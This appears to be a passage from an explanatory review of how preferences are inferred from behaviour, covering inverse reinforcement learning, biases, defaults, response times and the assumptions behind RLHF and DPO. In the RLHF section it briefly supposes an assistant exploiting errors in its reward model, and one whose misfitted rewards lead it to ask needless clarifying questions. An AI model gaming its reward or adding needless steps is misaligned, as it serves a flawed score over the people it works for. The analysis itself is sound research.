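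Leaving is a good anchor because it means much the same thing at episode three as at episode thirty. It would be less suitable if readers who left at a cliffhanger kept wondering what happened, because leaving would then bother them more at some episodes than at others. The data can't test the value of zero assigned to leaving, but they can test the claim that leaving is final, because some readers may come back. The pricing predictions can also be tested. In a separate study, Lee and other colleagues used a natural experiment covering 10,000 series and over a million users, and found that moderate cuts in waiting times could raise revenue while drastic cuts could reduce paid reading. Such an experiment could show whether a model with the wrong anchor had mispredicted.

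### Fewer unknowns

Instead of fixing one reward in each state, the analyst can assume that a few features account for all of them. The driver's reward might be

r(s, a) = −θ₁ × (minutes on the road) + θ₂ × (minutes with a sea view)

In the earlier count, the driver's policy had twenty free numbers and her reward had thirty. Now the reward has only two unknowns, θ₁ and θ₂, and most policies would not fit the formula for any values of them. The data can therefore contradict this assumption, whereas they cannot contradict an anchor. If the driver avoids one junction far more than its delays would justify, the formula will fit poorly, and the analyst will know that something is missing.

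A good fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because some features of a reward do not affect behaviour. Suppose the driver also enjoys getting closer to work, and each stretch of road gives her an extra reward equal to the distance remaining at its start minus β times the distance remaining at its end. This has exactly the form of a shaping term, so she will choose the same roads however much weight she gives it. A formula that omits it will fit just as well, but its predictions may be wrong when the roads change. Van der Laan and colleagues warn more generally that a wrong formula can bias the estimated rewards and invalidate the confidence intervals for what would happen under other conditions.

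An analyst who doesn't know which features matter can look for the simplest reward that fits the behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) does this for rewards that change over time, as when an animal explores for a while, becomes thirsty and heads for water, and later goes home. Letting the reward change at every moment adds far more unknowns, so the paper chooses the reward that explains the behaviour with the fewest changes. Its algorithm finds this reward exactly by working backwards from the last moment and keeping the reward the same for as long as some constant reward can explain the behaviour.

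Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated agent that moved around a 25-cell grid for 50 steps, during which its reward changed five times. The algorithm found all five changes when given the agent's exact policy or 8 million recorded journeys, but it found an average of 3.5 from 1 million journeys and only 1.1 from 200,000. The researchers regard this as sensible caution, because the algorithm gives a simpler explanation when it has less data. But it could be a serious error when inferring human values. Someone whose priorities had changed five times would appear to have changed them once, and the analyst would be relying on wishes the person no longer had.

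Their second method assumes that the changing rewards are all mixtures of a few features, which it does not specify in advance. When the researchers added walls or sticky cells to the grid, the rewards it recovered did almost as well as the true ones and better than those from two earlier methods. The true rewards in that test were mixtures of two features, so the test shows that the method works when its assumption holds. The data could rule out a single unchanging reward, but not the principle of choosing the simplest reward, because there is always a simplest one.

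### Rewards that depend only on the state

Engineers often assume that a reward depends on where someone is and not on what they do there. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning relies on this assumption to get from choice probabilities to a reward. It writes its score for each move as

f = g(s) + βh(s') − h(s)

where g is meant to be the reward and h a potential. After fully successful training f is log π(a|s), as before, which for a state-only reward r(s) and a certain next state s' is r(s) + βV(s') − V(s). Write D(s) for the difference h(s) − V(s). Equating the two expressions gives

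g(s) − r(s) − D(s) + βD(s') = 0

Only the last term depends on the next state. If someone can reach two states from the same state, D must therefore have the same value at both. If chains of such pairs connect all the states, D equals a constant c everywhere and g(s) = r(s) + (1 − β)c, which is the true reward plus a constant.

Kang shows that the argument needs four conditions, and that dropping any one of them brings the ambiguity back. The true reward must depend only on the state, each action must lead to one certain next state, the links must connect every state, and the training must succeed completely. The second condition fails if, for example, the motorway leads to clear traffic or a jam with equal probability, while the coast road always leads to moderate traffic. A potential of 2 for clear traffic, 1 for moderate traffic and 0 for a jam then averages 1 on both roads, so comparing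 the roads does not rule it out. When outcomes are uncertain, the transition probabilities must vary enough to exclude every potential of this kind.

Robots can come close to meeting the conditions. Rawat and Rust describe a simulation by Justin Fu and colleagues in which a four-legged robot lost the use of two legs. A program trained by imitation failed completely, but with the reward from the adversarial method, the robot learned a new crawling gait. In that task, the designers mainly care about where the robot's body goes. People usually care about their actions as well, and Rawat and Rust note that economic applications rarely satisfy the assumption.

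Ruth's reward doesn't depend on state alone either, since she gets 1 for staying at home and 0 for leaving. An analyst who assumes a state-only reward will find that 1 for being at home, whatever she does there, and 2 for being at the park fit her behaviour perfectly. Under that reward, staying and walking would be equally good on the rerouted path, so the analyst would predict that she walks half the time.

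| Assumption | Staying at home | Walking | Each period in the park | Predicted chance of walking if the path leads home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying and the park are both worth 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Rewards in each state average 0 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 66% |
| Reward depends only on the state | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Ruth's true reward | 1 | 0 | 3 | 27% |

All four rows predict that Ruth walks the old path 55 percent of the time. Her data can't contradict the state-only assumption because they contain only one observed number. The driver's data could, because there a state-only reward has to match twenty observed numbers with only nine unknown differences.

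### Watching the same person in several environments

The simplest way to choose between the rows of the table is to reroute the path and see what Ruth does. On the new path both actions lead home, so they have the same future and differ only in reward. If she walks 27 percent of the time, walking is worth 1 less to her than staying. The analyst can then work out from her choices on the old path that the park must be worth 2 more than staying.

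This works because a false reward now has to fit both environments. Suppose it differs from the true one by the potential Φ on the old path and by another potential, Ψ, on the new one. Staying leads home on both paths, so 0.5 × Φ(home) = 0.5 × Ψ(home), and the two potentials agree at home. They agree in the park for the same reason. For walking, the two differences must also be equal:

Φ(home) − 0.5 × Φ(park) = Φ(home) − 0.5 × Φ(home)

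So Φ(home) = Φ(park). The potential is the same everywhere, and the reward is known up to a constant.

In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh studied the most favourable version of this idea, in which the analyst chooses the environments. Cao and colleagues' theorem needs only two sufficiently different environments. Rawat and Rust also report a proof by Paul Rolland and colleagues that a reward the analyst hasn't fully identified can still carry over to new environments if the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent.

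A small change may be enough in theory but help little in practice. Suppose the old path still leads to the park nine times out of ten and back home once. With unlimited data, this would identify the reward. But Ruth would walk 53 percent of the time and Omar, who likes walking and gets nothing from the park, 58 percent, compared with 27 and 88 percent when the path is fully rerouted. With the small change, an error of a few percentage points in an estimated frequency could make one of them look like the other.

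The method assumes that Ruth's tastes are the same in both environments and that she knows where the path leads in each. Suppose that she hasn't heard about the rerouting and still walks 55 percent of the time in the period the analyst observes. The analyst will mistake her ignorance for a taste for walking and conclude that walking is worth 0.20 more to her than staying, and the park 0.80 more. Apart from a constant, these values are the logarithms of her choice probabilities, the trivial reward under which all her behaviour is habit.

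More environments can expose such errors. Observing the driver in two environments gives forty numbers and leaves twenty-nine unknown differences in reward, so if her tastes changed or she held a false belief, there would often be no reward that fits both. In Ruth's case there are two observed numbers and two unknown differences, so the analyst would need a third path, or would have to keep watching until she noticed the change. But real interventions are scarce, and *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* finds that transport research still has limited evidence on actual interventions and on transfer from one network to another.

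### Discount factors

Most of this work also takes the discount factor as known. Van der Laan and colleagues do so explicitly, because identifying it from choices requires further assumptions or other information. A wrong value can badly distort the inferred reward without affecting the fit. Suppose the analyst knows that staying is worth 1 to Ruth and walking 0, but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when hers is 0.5. The reward for the park that fits her behaviour is then 1.9, but the true reward is 3. The analyst underestimates how much she enjoys the park because they overestimate how much she cares about the future.

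According to Rawat and Rust, Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord proved in 2020 that the discount factor can be identified under certain restrictions on rewards, if people's beliefs match the facts. The useful restrictions are those under which something changes the future without changing the present reward. In the serialised fiction example, suppose two groups of readers have reached the same free episode. For one group the next episode is also free, and 5 percent of them will leave when they reach it. The other group will have to pay for the next episode, and 20 percent will leave. If the price of the next episode doesn't affect how much anyone enjoys this one, any difference in the groups' behaviour now must come from what they expect next.

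With leaving as the anchor, the next episode has a V of 3.00 for the first group and 1.61 for the second, a difference of 1.39. If 95 percent of the first group and 84.5 percent of the second read the present episode, their log-odds of reading it are 2.94 and 1.70, which differ by 1.25 before rounding. Dividing 1.25 by 1.39 gives a discount factor of 0.9.

The calculation fails if the second group doesn't know that it will have to pay, or if resentment about the coming charge spoils the present episode. The data could sometimes reveal this, for example if the calculated discount factor came out above 1. The equation can also have more than one solution when the effects extend over several periods. If a change raises reward by 1 next period and lowers it by 1 in the period after, and behaviour shows that the change is worth 0.24 now, then β − β² = 0.24, and the discount factor could be 0.4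 or 0.6.

### Beliefs that match the facts

An analyst who already knows the reward can infer people's beliefs from their choices and then check whether those beliefs match the facts, as in the earlier example of tennis serves.

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, studied how leading professionals choose between serving to the receiver's left, right or body. From match records they estimated how likely each serve was to go in and to win the point, given the score and the directions of the two previous first serves. They then computed the best choice in every situation. Rafael Nadal won 71 percent of his service games against Novak Djokovic, and the computed strategy would have raised this to 91.5 percent. Djokovic's figure when serving to Nadal would have risen from 83 to 93.7 percent. The gains are large because tennis scoring magnifies small improvements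 in the share of points won. A server who goes from winning 50 percent of points to 55 percent goes from winning 50 percent of games to 62.3 percent.

To find out why the players fell short, Anderson and colleagues compared three planners: one that maximises the chance of winning each serve, one that does so for each point, and one that does so for the whole game. For each planner, they estimated the beliefs that would best account for the player's serves. The data usually ruled out the serve planner, because players aim their first and second serves differently, as they would if they knew that missing the first doesn't lose the point. The game planner required beliefs much more pessimistic than the match records justified. The point planner usually fitted best, and given the beliefs it implied, planning for the whole game would have added almost nothing. Anderson and colleagues conclude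 that the players fell short mainly because they had false beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths, not because they were unable to optimise.

This is good evidence that the data can contradict the assumption of correct beliefs when the analyst knows the reward. But the estimated beliefs still depend on the assumed planner, since the same serves imply different beliefs for someone who plans one point and someone who plans the whole game. They also depend on the assumed reward, so a player who was protecting a sore shoulder or saving a surprise for later in the match might appear to have false beliefs. The calculation also holds the receiver's behaviour fixed, but opponents would eventually learn the computed strategy, so Anderson and colleagues don't advise players to adopt it. Earlier studies, including one of nearly 500,000 serves, had found that different serve directions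 win about equally often, as they should if players are choosing well.

Asking players where they are aiming can be misleading. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) reports an experiment in which college players named their targets. The researchers estimated how accurately each player served and computed the best place for that player to aim. The stated targets were consistently too aggressive. The centres of the actual serves tended to lie further inside the court, much closer to the best place to aim. Someone who relied on the stated targets would have concluded that the players badly misjudged the risk of a fault, when their serves showed that they largely allowed for it.

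## Using other evidence to tell mistakes from preferences

In tennis, researchers could trace the players' shortfalls to false beliefs because they knew that servers want to win. For most behaviour, nobody knows the reward in advance, so an analyst who doubts that people plan well needs other evidence, such as how they behave on a task with a clear goal or how long they take to decide. Some economists instead judge which of a person's choices should count as evidence of their preferences. All of these methods rule out some explanations, but partly by assumption.

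### Learning biases where the reward is known

Suppose Ruth plays a board game every week, and the analyst knows she wants to win. The analyst might learn from her moves that she never looks more than two turns ahead. If she plans her walks in the same way, the analyst can use this model of her planning to work out from her walks how much she likes the park.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tried this on simulated people who moved around a 14-by-14 grid with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Some planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, discounted hyperbolically, or misjudged how reliably their moves would work. Each type also had a noisy version that chose its moves by softmax.

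The researchers trained a neural network to imitate a person's planning on 7,000 grids with known rewards. They then kept the network fixed and adjusted the rewards on 1,000 other grids until the network's output matched the person's behaviour. In a second method, which used no known rewards, they started with a network trained to plan perfectly, then adjusted the network and the rewards together, assuming that people are close to optimal.

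The table gives the true reward that a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. Each figure is an average over six types of person.

| Treatment of the planner | People without random noise | People with softmax noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes softmax choice | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learns from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
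| Network that learns without known rewards | 87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation that assumes perfect planning | 96% | 48% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than giving the same network a fixed assumption. But the exact calculation, which assumed perfect planning, did better still for every person without noise, even the biased ones. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network lost far more by only approximating planning than it gained by learning biases. The results for noisy people support that conclusion less well, since the exact calculation recovered less than 9 percent of the reward for two of the six types.

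Choosing a method by how well it predicts behaviour can mean picking one that learns almost nothing about what the person wants. A version of the second method that started from an untrained network predicted 72 percent of a perfect planner's moves on new grids, more than any other method, but recovered only 2.6 percent of the available reward. The exact calculation recovered 98 percent of that planner's reward but predicted only 26 percent of the moves, partly because several moves are often equally good.

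An analyst can test a learned planner on further tasks with known rewards, but has to assume that it also applies where the reward is unknown, because the data can't show this. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different rules of thumb for different tasks. Calling the reward "known" also involves a normative assumption. If Ruth enjoys letting her nephew win, the analyst will mistake her kindness for poor planning and carry the error over to the park.

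Later work found that departures from perfect planning can even make rewards easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person walks away from a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so her behaviour doesn't show which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. Her choice helps only an analyst who already knows she is an optimist.

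Uncertainty can also help, as Cassidy Laidlaw and Stuart Russell showed in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021). Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat patients for a disease. If every diagnosis were certain, the doctor would treat exactly those who had it, and an observer could not tell how bad the doctor considered a missed case compared with a needless treatment. A doctor who instead treats everyone whose chance of having the disease is above 10 percent must consider a missed case nine times as bad. Laidlaw and Russell prove that such decisions can identify the trade-off even for some suboptimal decision makers, but whether they do depends on the kind of error. A doctor who believed every risk was double its true size would treat at a true risk of 10 percent while thinking it was 20, and would consider a missed case only four times as bad.

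### Inferring tastes, beliefs and biases together

An analyst can write down a few well-known biases and use the data to choose between them, instead of learning a planner from scratch. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Its model divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k is the strength of the discounting. The model covers both naive people, who don't foresee that a temptation will grow as they get closer to it, and sophisticated people, who foresee this and plan around it.

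In their main example, Alice sets off towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. In a simplified version with k = 1, the shop is three steps away and the café is five. At the start she divides the doughnut's value by 4 and the café's by 6, so she heads for the café only if it is worth more than 1.5 times as much to her as the doughnut. At the shop door the doughnut has its full value and the café, two steps further on, has a third of its value, so she goes in only if the café is worth less than 3 times as much as the doughnut. If Alice is naive, this one walk shows that the café's value to her is between 1.5 and 3 times the doughnut's.

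Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Her detour has other possible explanations, such as that she was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed. Evans and colleagues therefore start with a range of possible tastes, beliefs and biases, and use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each combination is given her route.

In another case, someone went to the doughnut shop twice and took the long route to the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting would imply a preference for doughnuts and treat the café trip as noise.

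To check such conclusions, the researchers asked people to interpret the same walks. Of 50 people who saw the two doughnut trips and the café trip, 54 percent said the walker preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly divided. In another experiment, 120 people were told that the walker knew the area and had gone to the café before, and they rated temptation the best explanation. Without this background, explanations based on false beliefs or different tastes did better than temptation, both with people and in the model.

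These experiments show that the model's interpretations of behaviour are similar to people's, but not that either are right, because the human judges rely on the same kind of normative assumptions that an analyst would want to justify. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority. The walks can provide evidence for one listed bias over another, but they can't show that the list is complete. The model also treats Alice's undiscounted values as her real preferences, which settles in advance whether her wish at the start of the walk or at the shop door should count.

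### People who are still learning what they like

Alice knows how much she likes doughnuts, but someone who has just joined a film service may not know whether she likes thrillers, and some of her early choices will be experiments. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from such a person's choices. She finds out how much she enjoys each film, but the observer sees only which films she watches.

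One of their two models assumes only that, as she learns, her average loss compared with always choosing the best genre shrinks to zero. At each step, the observer can then guess that her favourite genre is the one she chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, someone who acted on these guesses would lose at most 1 more in total than she does.

But under this model no method can be sure of recovering the rest of her reward. Suppose she only watches thrillers. She loses nothing by this if thrillers are worth 1 to her and everything else 0, or if all genres are equally good. Both cases produce the same log, so the observer's guess at each step will be far from the truth in at least one of them.

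The other model assumes that she chooses by softmax from her current estimates of each genre's value, and that these estimates approach the true values. The observer can then estimate her values by taking logarithms of how often she chooses each genre. Suppose her true values for thrillers, comedies and documentaries are 2, 1 and 0, and she watches 10 films of each genre before switching to softmax choice with the true values. After 60 films in total, the expected counts imply that she values thrillers 0.55 more than comedies, when the true difference is 1. After 600 films the figure is 0.96. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error goes to zero in this model if the sum of the rewards is known. They conjecture a similar bound for the error in her long-run choice probabilities.

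A log can show that her choices have settled down, but not whether she discovered an existing taste for thrillers or acquired one by watching them. The model assumes that her later choices are closer to what she really values. This seems reasonable for film genres but much less so for gambling, where experience might teach someone what she enjoys or create a compulsion.

### Deciding which choices count

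Economists who evaluate policies also have to decide which choices to trust. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a way to do this without a model of the planner. They distinguish the options from "ancillary conditions", features of the situation that may affect a choice but that someone choosing on the person's behalf would ignore, such as the order of the options or an arbitrary number seen beforehand. Roughly, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

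Suppose a student would pay up to $9 for a bottle of wine after seeing a low number and up to $28 after seeing a high one. After either number, she chooses the wine over $8 and $30 over the wine, so those choices are unambiguous. Between $9 and $28, her choice depends on which number she saw, so the criterion doesn't rank the wine against the money. Bernheim and Rangel argue that no other criterion can settle more comparisons without overruling some of the choices that count.

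The criterion also doesn't settle the case of Tom, whose choice between $10 and $15 a day later depends on how soon the payments are. Asking him which of his choices should count wouldn't settle it either, because he would have to answer at a particular time, and any answer he gave before the money was available would be another choice made at a distance. Asking him to choose between his answers would repeat the problem.

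Bernheim and Rangel reduce the ambiguity by excluding choices in which a person misunderstands her options. In one of their examples, American visitors to Britain look only to the left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. They define a mistake as a choice that is made under suspect conditions like these and conflicts with choices made under better ones. Evidence that conditions are suspect can come from sources other than behaviour. If someone makes one choice after hearing all the information aloud and a different one when part of it is in writing, we would trust the first choice if we learned that the room was dark. Similarly, because neuroscience suggests that cues associated with a drug disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward, Bernheim and Rangel give more weight to an addicted person's choices when those cues are absent.

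Another way to handle a mistake is to keep the suspect choice and reinterpret it. In discussing this approach, Bernheim and Rangel cite Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, who have argued that choices alone cannot identify preferences. The visitor chose to cross what she took to be an empty road, which tells us she wanted to get to the other side. Excluding her choice would throw that information away. But to reinterpret it, the analyst has to know what options she thought she had, and Bernheim and Rangel suspect that this is usually beyond current science.

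Whether the visitor looked the wrong way is a question of fact. We make a normative assumption when we say that her choice shouldn't count as a wish to be hit by a bus, though nobody would dispute it. People do disagree about Tom's case. Some think he sees his interests more clearly when a reward is far off, and others think he appreciates a reward properly only when it is at hand.

### People who choose differently under two defaults

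A company often sees each customer choose only once, so it can't tell whose choices would change under other conditions. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows how much it can still infer. In the paper's example, a company wants to use customers' data for advertising, and 40 percent of customers allow it when they have to opt in, compared with 65 percent when they have to opt out.

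Suppose the company assigns customers to the two policies at random, and nobody goes against a default just because it is the default. Then anyone who opts in would also have agreed under the other policy, and anyone who opts out would also have refused. The company can infer how many of every 100 customers are in each of the following groups, without knowing who belongs to which.

| Customers | If they have to opt in | If they have to opt out | Inferred preference |
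|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Agree | Agree | Share the data |
| 35 | Refuse | Refuse | Keep the data private |
| 25 | Refuse | Agree | Unknown |

Of the 75 customers who choose consistently, 40 (53 percent) prefer to share their data. The proportion among all 100 customers is between 40 percent, if the other 25 all prefer privacy, and 65 percent, if none of them do.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody defies the default. Without it, as many as 35 customers in 100 might do the opposite of whatever the default is, and the share who prefer to give their data could be from 5 to 100 percent. The company could look for these customers by showing the same people both policies, though seeing one policy might affect how they respond to the other.

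The company can make sure that the assignment is random, but it can't use these choices to test the main normative assumption, that consistent customers choose what they prefer. Customers who misread the privacy notice in the same way under both policies would choose consistently and be wrong both times. Goldin and Reck give the example of present-biased people who take a smaller, earlier payment whichever payment is the default.

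To learn about the other 25, the company needs to know why they follow the default. If the reason is temperament and has nothing to do with privacy, about 53 percent of them may also prefer to share. If they follow it because they have little at stake, they could easily differ from the rest.

Goldin and Reck suggest changing how carefully people choose without changing what they want. Suppose the company gives some customers more time, and 45 percent of them agree under opt-in and 60 percent under opt-out. Then 45 customers in 100 agree under both policies and 40 refuse under both. Ten more customers than before choose consistently, and five of them prefer to share. This calculation assumes that the extra time makes no one less consistent and changes no one's preference.

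Goldin and Reck also applied their methods to workplace pensions with different defaults. A sizeable majority of the consistent employees preferred to enrol, and so did a majority of all employees, under assumptions the researchers consider plausible. People likely to leave the firm within two years were more inclined not to enrol.

### How long people take to choose

Inferring that someone prefers x because she chooses it over y 60 percent of the time requires an assumption about noise. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, describe a person who repeatedly chooses between 1 for certain and a one-in-twenty chance of 20, and whose attitude to risk varies. She takes the certain payment 60 percent of the time, yet on average the lottery is worth 0.05 more to her. This is possible because she can favour the lottery by as much as 2.31 but never favours the certain payment by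 more than 0.83.

Choice percentages can't reveal such lopsidedness, but response times might. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that people choose faster when the gap between the values of the two options is larger at that moment. Suppose we watch someone make 100 choices, and she picks x 60 times and y 40 times. The ratio is 60/40 = 1.5. Their criterion is that for every time limit t,

(share of the y choices made within t) ≤ 1.5 × (share of the x choices made within t)

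If this holds, she prefers x to y or is indifferent between them. Suppose she makes six of her 60 x choices (10 percent) within one second. Then at most six of her 40 y choices (15 percent) may be that fast. In other words, within any time limit, she must have chosen x at least as often as y. If she makes eight of her y choices (20 percent) within one second, the criterion fails, and the analyst can't draw a conclusion without further assumptions.

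The proof relies on people choosing faster when the gap in value is larger, so a choice made within one second means that the gap was larger than some fixed size. If x leads the count at every time limit, gaps larger than any given size favour x at least as often as y, so the average gap can't favour y. This holds whatever size of gap corresponds to one second. In the lottery example, about half of the person's lottery choices would be faster than any of her choices of the certain payment, so the criterion would not support concluding that she prefers the certain payment.

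An analyst who assumes symmetric noise can also compare options the person has never chosen between. Suppose she picks z over x 60 percent of the time. The analyst finds the time within which she has made two thirds (40/60) of her z choices. Under symmetry, the gap that corresponds to this time is exactly twice the average gap between z and x. If she picks z over y 80 percent of the time, the analyst finds the time within which she has made a quarter (20/80) of those z choices. If the time for x is longer than the time for y, x is closer in value to z, so she prefers x to y. Comparing average or median response times could give the wrong answer.

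Good evidence links speed to value in simple tasks. People are quicker to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are far apart, and quicker to choose between colours when they like one much more than the other. For risky choices, researchers have had to use a logit model to estimate the values from choices, so those tests rely on the kind of assumption about noise that the criterion is meant to avoid.

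The criterion also assumes that people pick whichever option has the higher value at that moment. This is a normative assumption, because response times are also behaviour and the impossibility theorem applies to them too. Response times can help with random noise, but they don't show whether a quick choice comes from a strong preference or a strong impulse. Someone who wants to give up smoking may light a cigarette without hesitation, and the criterion would count this as strong evidence that she prefers to smoke.

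### Response times in the training of AI systems

When people compare two AI answers, the record usually shows which one they preferred but not by how much. Response times could fill this gap at almost no cost. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a model from psychology in which evidence for each option builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold. The choice probabilities are those of the Bradley–Terry model, apart from the scale. If we record a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1, then in suitable units

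reward difference = (average choice) / (average decision time)

Decision times help most when one answer is much better than the other. With a reward difference of 3, people choose the worse answer, B, about 25 times in 10,000, and with a difference of 4, about 3 times. Distinguishing these two cases by choices alone would take thousands of comparisons. But the average decision time falls from 0.33 to 0.25, which is much easier to detect.

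The analyst has to estimate the average decision time for every pair of answers, and errors in those estimates would distort the rewards. Sawarni and colleagues designed a training objective in which these errors, if small, cancel out to a first approximation. They tested it on a collection of about 500,000 AI-generated images, using an existing scoring model as the true reward. Their method recovered the reward more accurately than one that used only choices. However, they simulated both the choices and the response times with the same psychological model that the method assumes. The experiment therefore tests the statistical method but doesn't show that real people's response times follow the model.

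In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) make a weaker assumption and test it on real data. Some people respond more slowly than others, so the method compares response times only within groups of similar judgements, such as those by one annotator. It ranks the judgements in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to assign larger reward differences to the faster ones. On simulated data, the method needed 61 to 83 percent as many comparisons to match the Bradley–Terry model.

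The real data came from 227 crowdworkers, with four judgements of each pair of AI answers. Response times were not a useful signal in this data. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this was because the recorded times included the time annotators spent rating the strength of their preferences and justifying them. Using these strength ratings improved accuracy on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Using the agreement among the four annotators improved it by 3.0 points, and this version needed about 30 percent fewer comparisons to match the Bradley–Terry model.

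Agreement between people doesn't measure how strongly they prefer an answer. Four annotators who all find one answer slightly better will agree completely, while four with strong preferences may split two against two. The benchmark shows that agreement helps predict which answers people will call better, but it can't show how much better those answers are for anyone. Using agreement to measure that is therefore a normative assumption.

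## Auditing the assumptions behind learning from human comparisons

Training on human comparisons usually relies only on the choices and ignores response times and agreement. Developers train an assistant on these choices using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or a shortcut called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Both methods need a forward model of the person who compares the answers, and its assumptions come in at different steps.

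### From a comparison to a trained assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides RLHF into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on human-written answers. People then compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the fine-tuned model so that its answers earn higher rewards.

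In one example, someone asked two systems who the president of South Africa was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources, and the person preferred that answer. The preferred answer was more up to date, longer and more cautious, and we can't tell from the record which of these differences mattered.

Fitting the reward model assumes that each answer has one reward, that all annotators share it, and that they can see whatever affects it. It also assumes that their choices depend only on the difference between the two answers' rewards and a common level of noise. The last stage also assumes that the reward model is right about answers nobody has compared.

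An assistant that maximised the reward alone might exploit errors in the reward model, so developers maximise

(average reward) − τ × (divergence from the starting model)

The starting model comes from the first stage, the divergence measures how far the assistant's answer probabilities have moved from it, and τ sets the price of moving. The best policy has an exact formula:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

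Here x is the prompt, y the answer and π₀ the starting model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one.

DPO runs this formula backwards, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, explain. Taking logarithms gives

r(x, y) = τ log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + τ log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards, and Z(x) cancels because both answers have the same prompt. Developers can therefore adjust the policy directly until the rewards it implies fit the comparisons. DPO needs no separate reward model, but it makes all the same assumptions about the annotators.

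Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 73 percent of the time and the starting model gives both equally often. At τ = 1, the trained assistant gives A 2.7 times as often as B. At τ = 0.1, it gives A about 22,000 times as often, so the people who preferred B will almost never see it.

### Constants that comparisons cannot reveal

As with any softmax choice, we can't infer from comparisons a constant added to the reward of every answer to one prompt. The constant doesn't change the policy either. Adding 5, for example, multiplies both Z(x) and every answer's exp(r/τ) by exp(5/τ), so the factor cancels.

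The constant matters once someone compares rewards across prompts. A developer might discard prompts whose answers score badly, or pass a conversation to a human when the score falls below a threshold. The comparisons provide no basis for either decision, because they don't determine whether an answer scoring 2 on a medical question is better than an answer scoring 1 on a request for a joke.

Comparing answers to one prompt at a time can also mislead when an answer affects which prompt comes next. Suppose a user's question is ambiguous. Answering directly is worth 1. Asking for clarification is worth 0 and leads to a second prompt, where the best answer is worth 0.5. Answering directly is better, with a total of 1 rather than 0.5. Now add 2 to the value of every answer to the second prompt. Annotators who compare answers to one prompt at a time would make the same choices, but asking for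 clarification now leads to a total of 2.5. An assistant trained on these totals would ask unnecessary questions. Having annotators compare whole conversations would avoid this.

### How reliably people judge

A win rate of 73 percent means log-odds of log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Choices reveal rewards only in units of the noise σ, so the reward gap is about 1 if σ = 1, but about 2 if people judge half as reliably (σ = 2). If σ is the same for every comparison, the developer doesn't need to know it, because doubling both the rewards and τ gives the same policy, and developers can adjust τ by looking at the results.

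Trouble starts when people judge some qualities more reliably than others. Take three answers to a question about tax:

| Answer | True reward | How people judge it against the short, correct answer | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 0 | | 0 |
| Long and correct | −1 | Length is easy to judge (σ = 1): it loses 73% of the time | −1 |
| Short and wrong | −1.5 | Errors are hard to spot (σ = 2): it loses 68% of the time | −0.75 |

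The fitted rewards rank the short, wrong answer above the long, correct one. If annotators never compare those two answers directly, nothing in the data contradicts this ranking. The reward model predicts that annotators would choose the wrong answer in 56 percent of such comparisons, whereas people with any ordinary amount of noise in their judgments would choose it less than half the time. A developer can test the assumption by asking annotators to compare the two answers directly.

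A failed test wouldn't show what had gone wrong, because differences between annotators can produce similar contradictions. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fits a scale as part of DPO but does not treat that scale as a measure of annotation noise, since people may also disagree because the task is vague or their preferences differ.

Cognitive bias is a worse problem than noise. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people choose the better answer more than half the time, however noisy their choices are. A biased person may choose the worse answer most of the time, and no value of the noise parameter σ can represent that.

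Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tried to reduce the influence of such choices. They paired an unbiased answer with a biased one for each of about 29,000 test questions designed to elicit 29 biases, such as anchoring. They simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A language model estimated how likely each choice was to reflect a bias, and the researchers gave suspect choices less weight when training the reward model.

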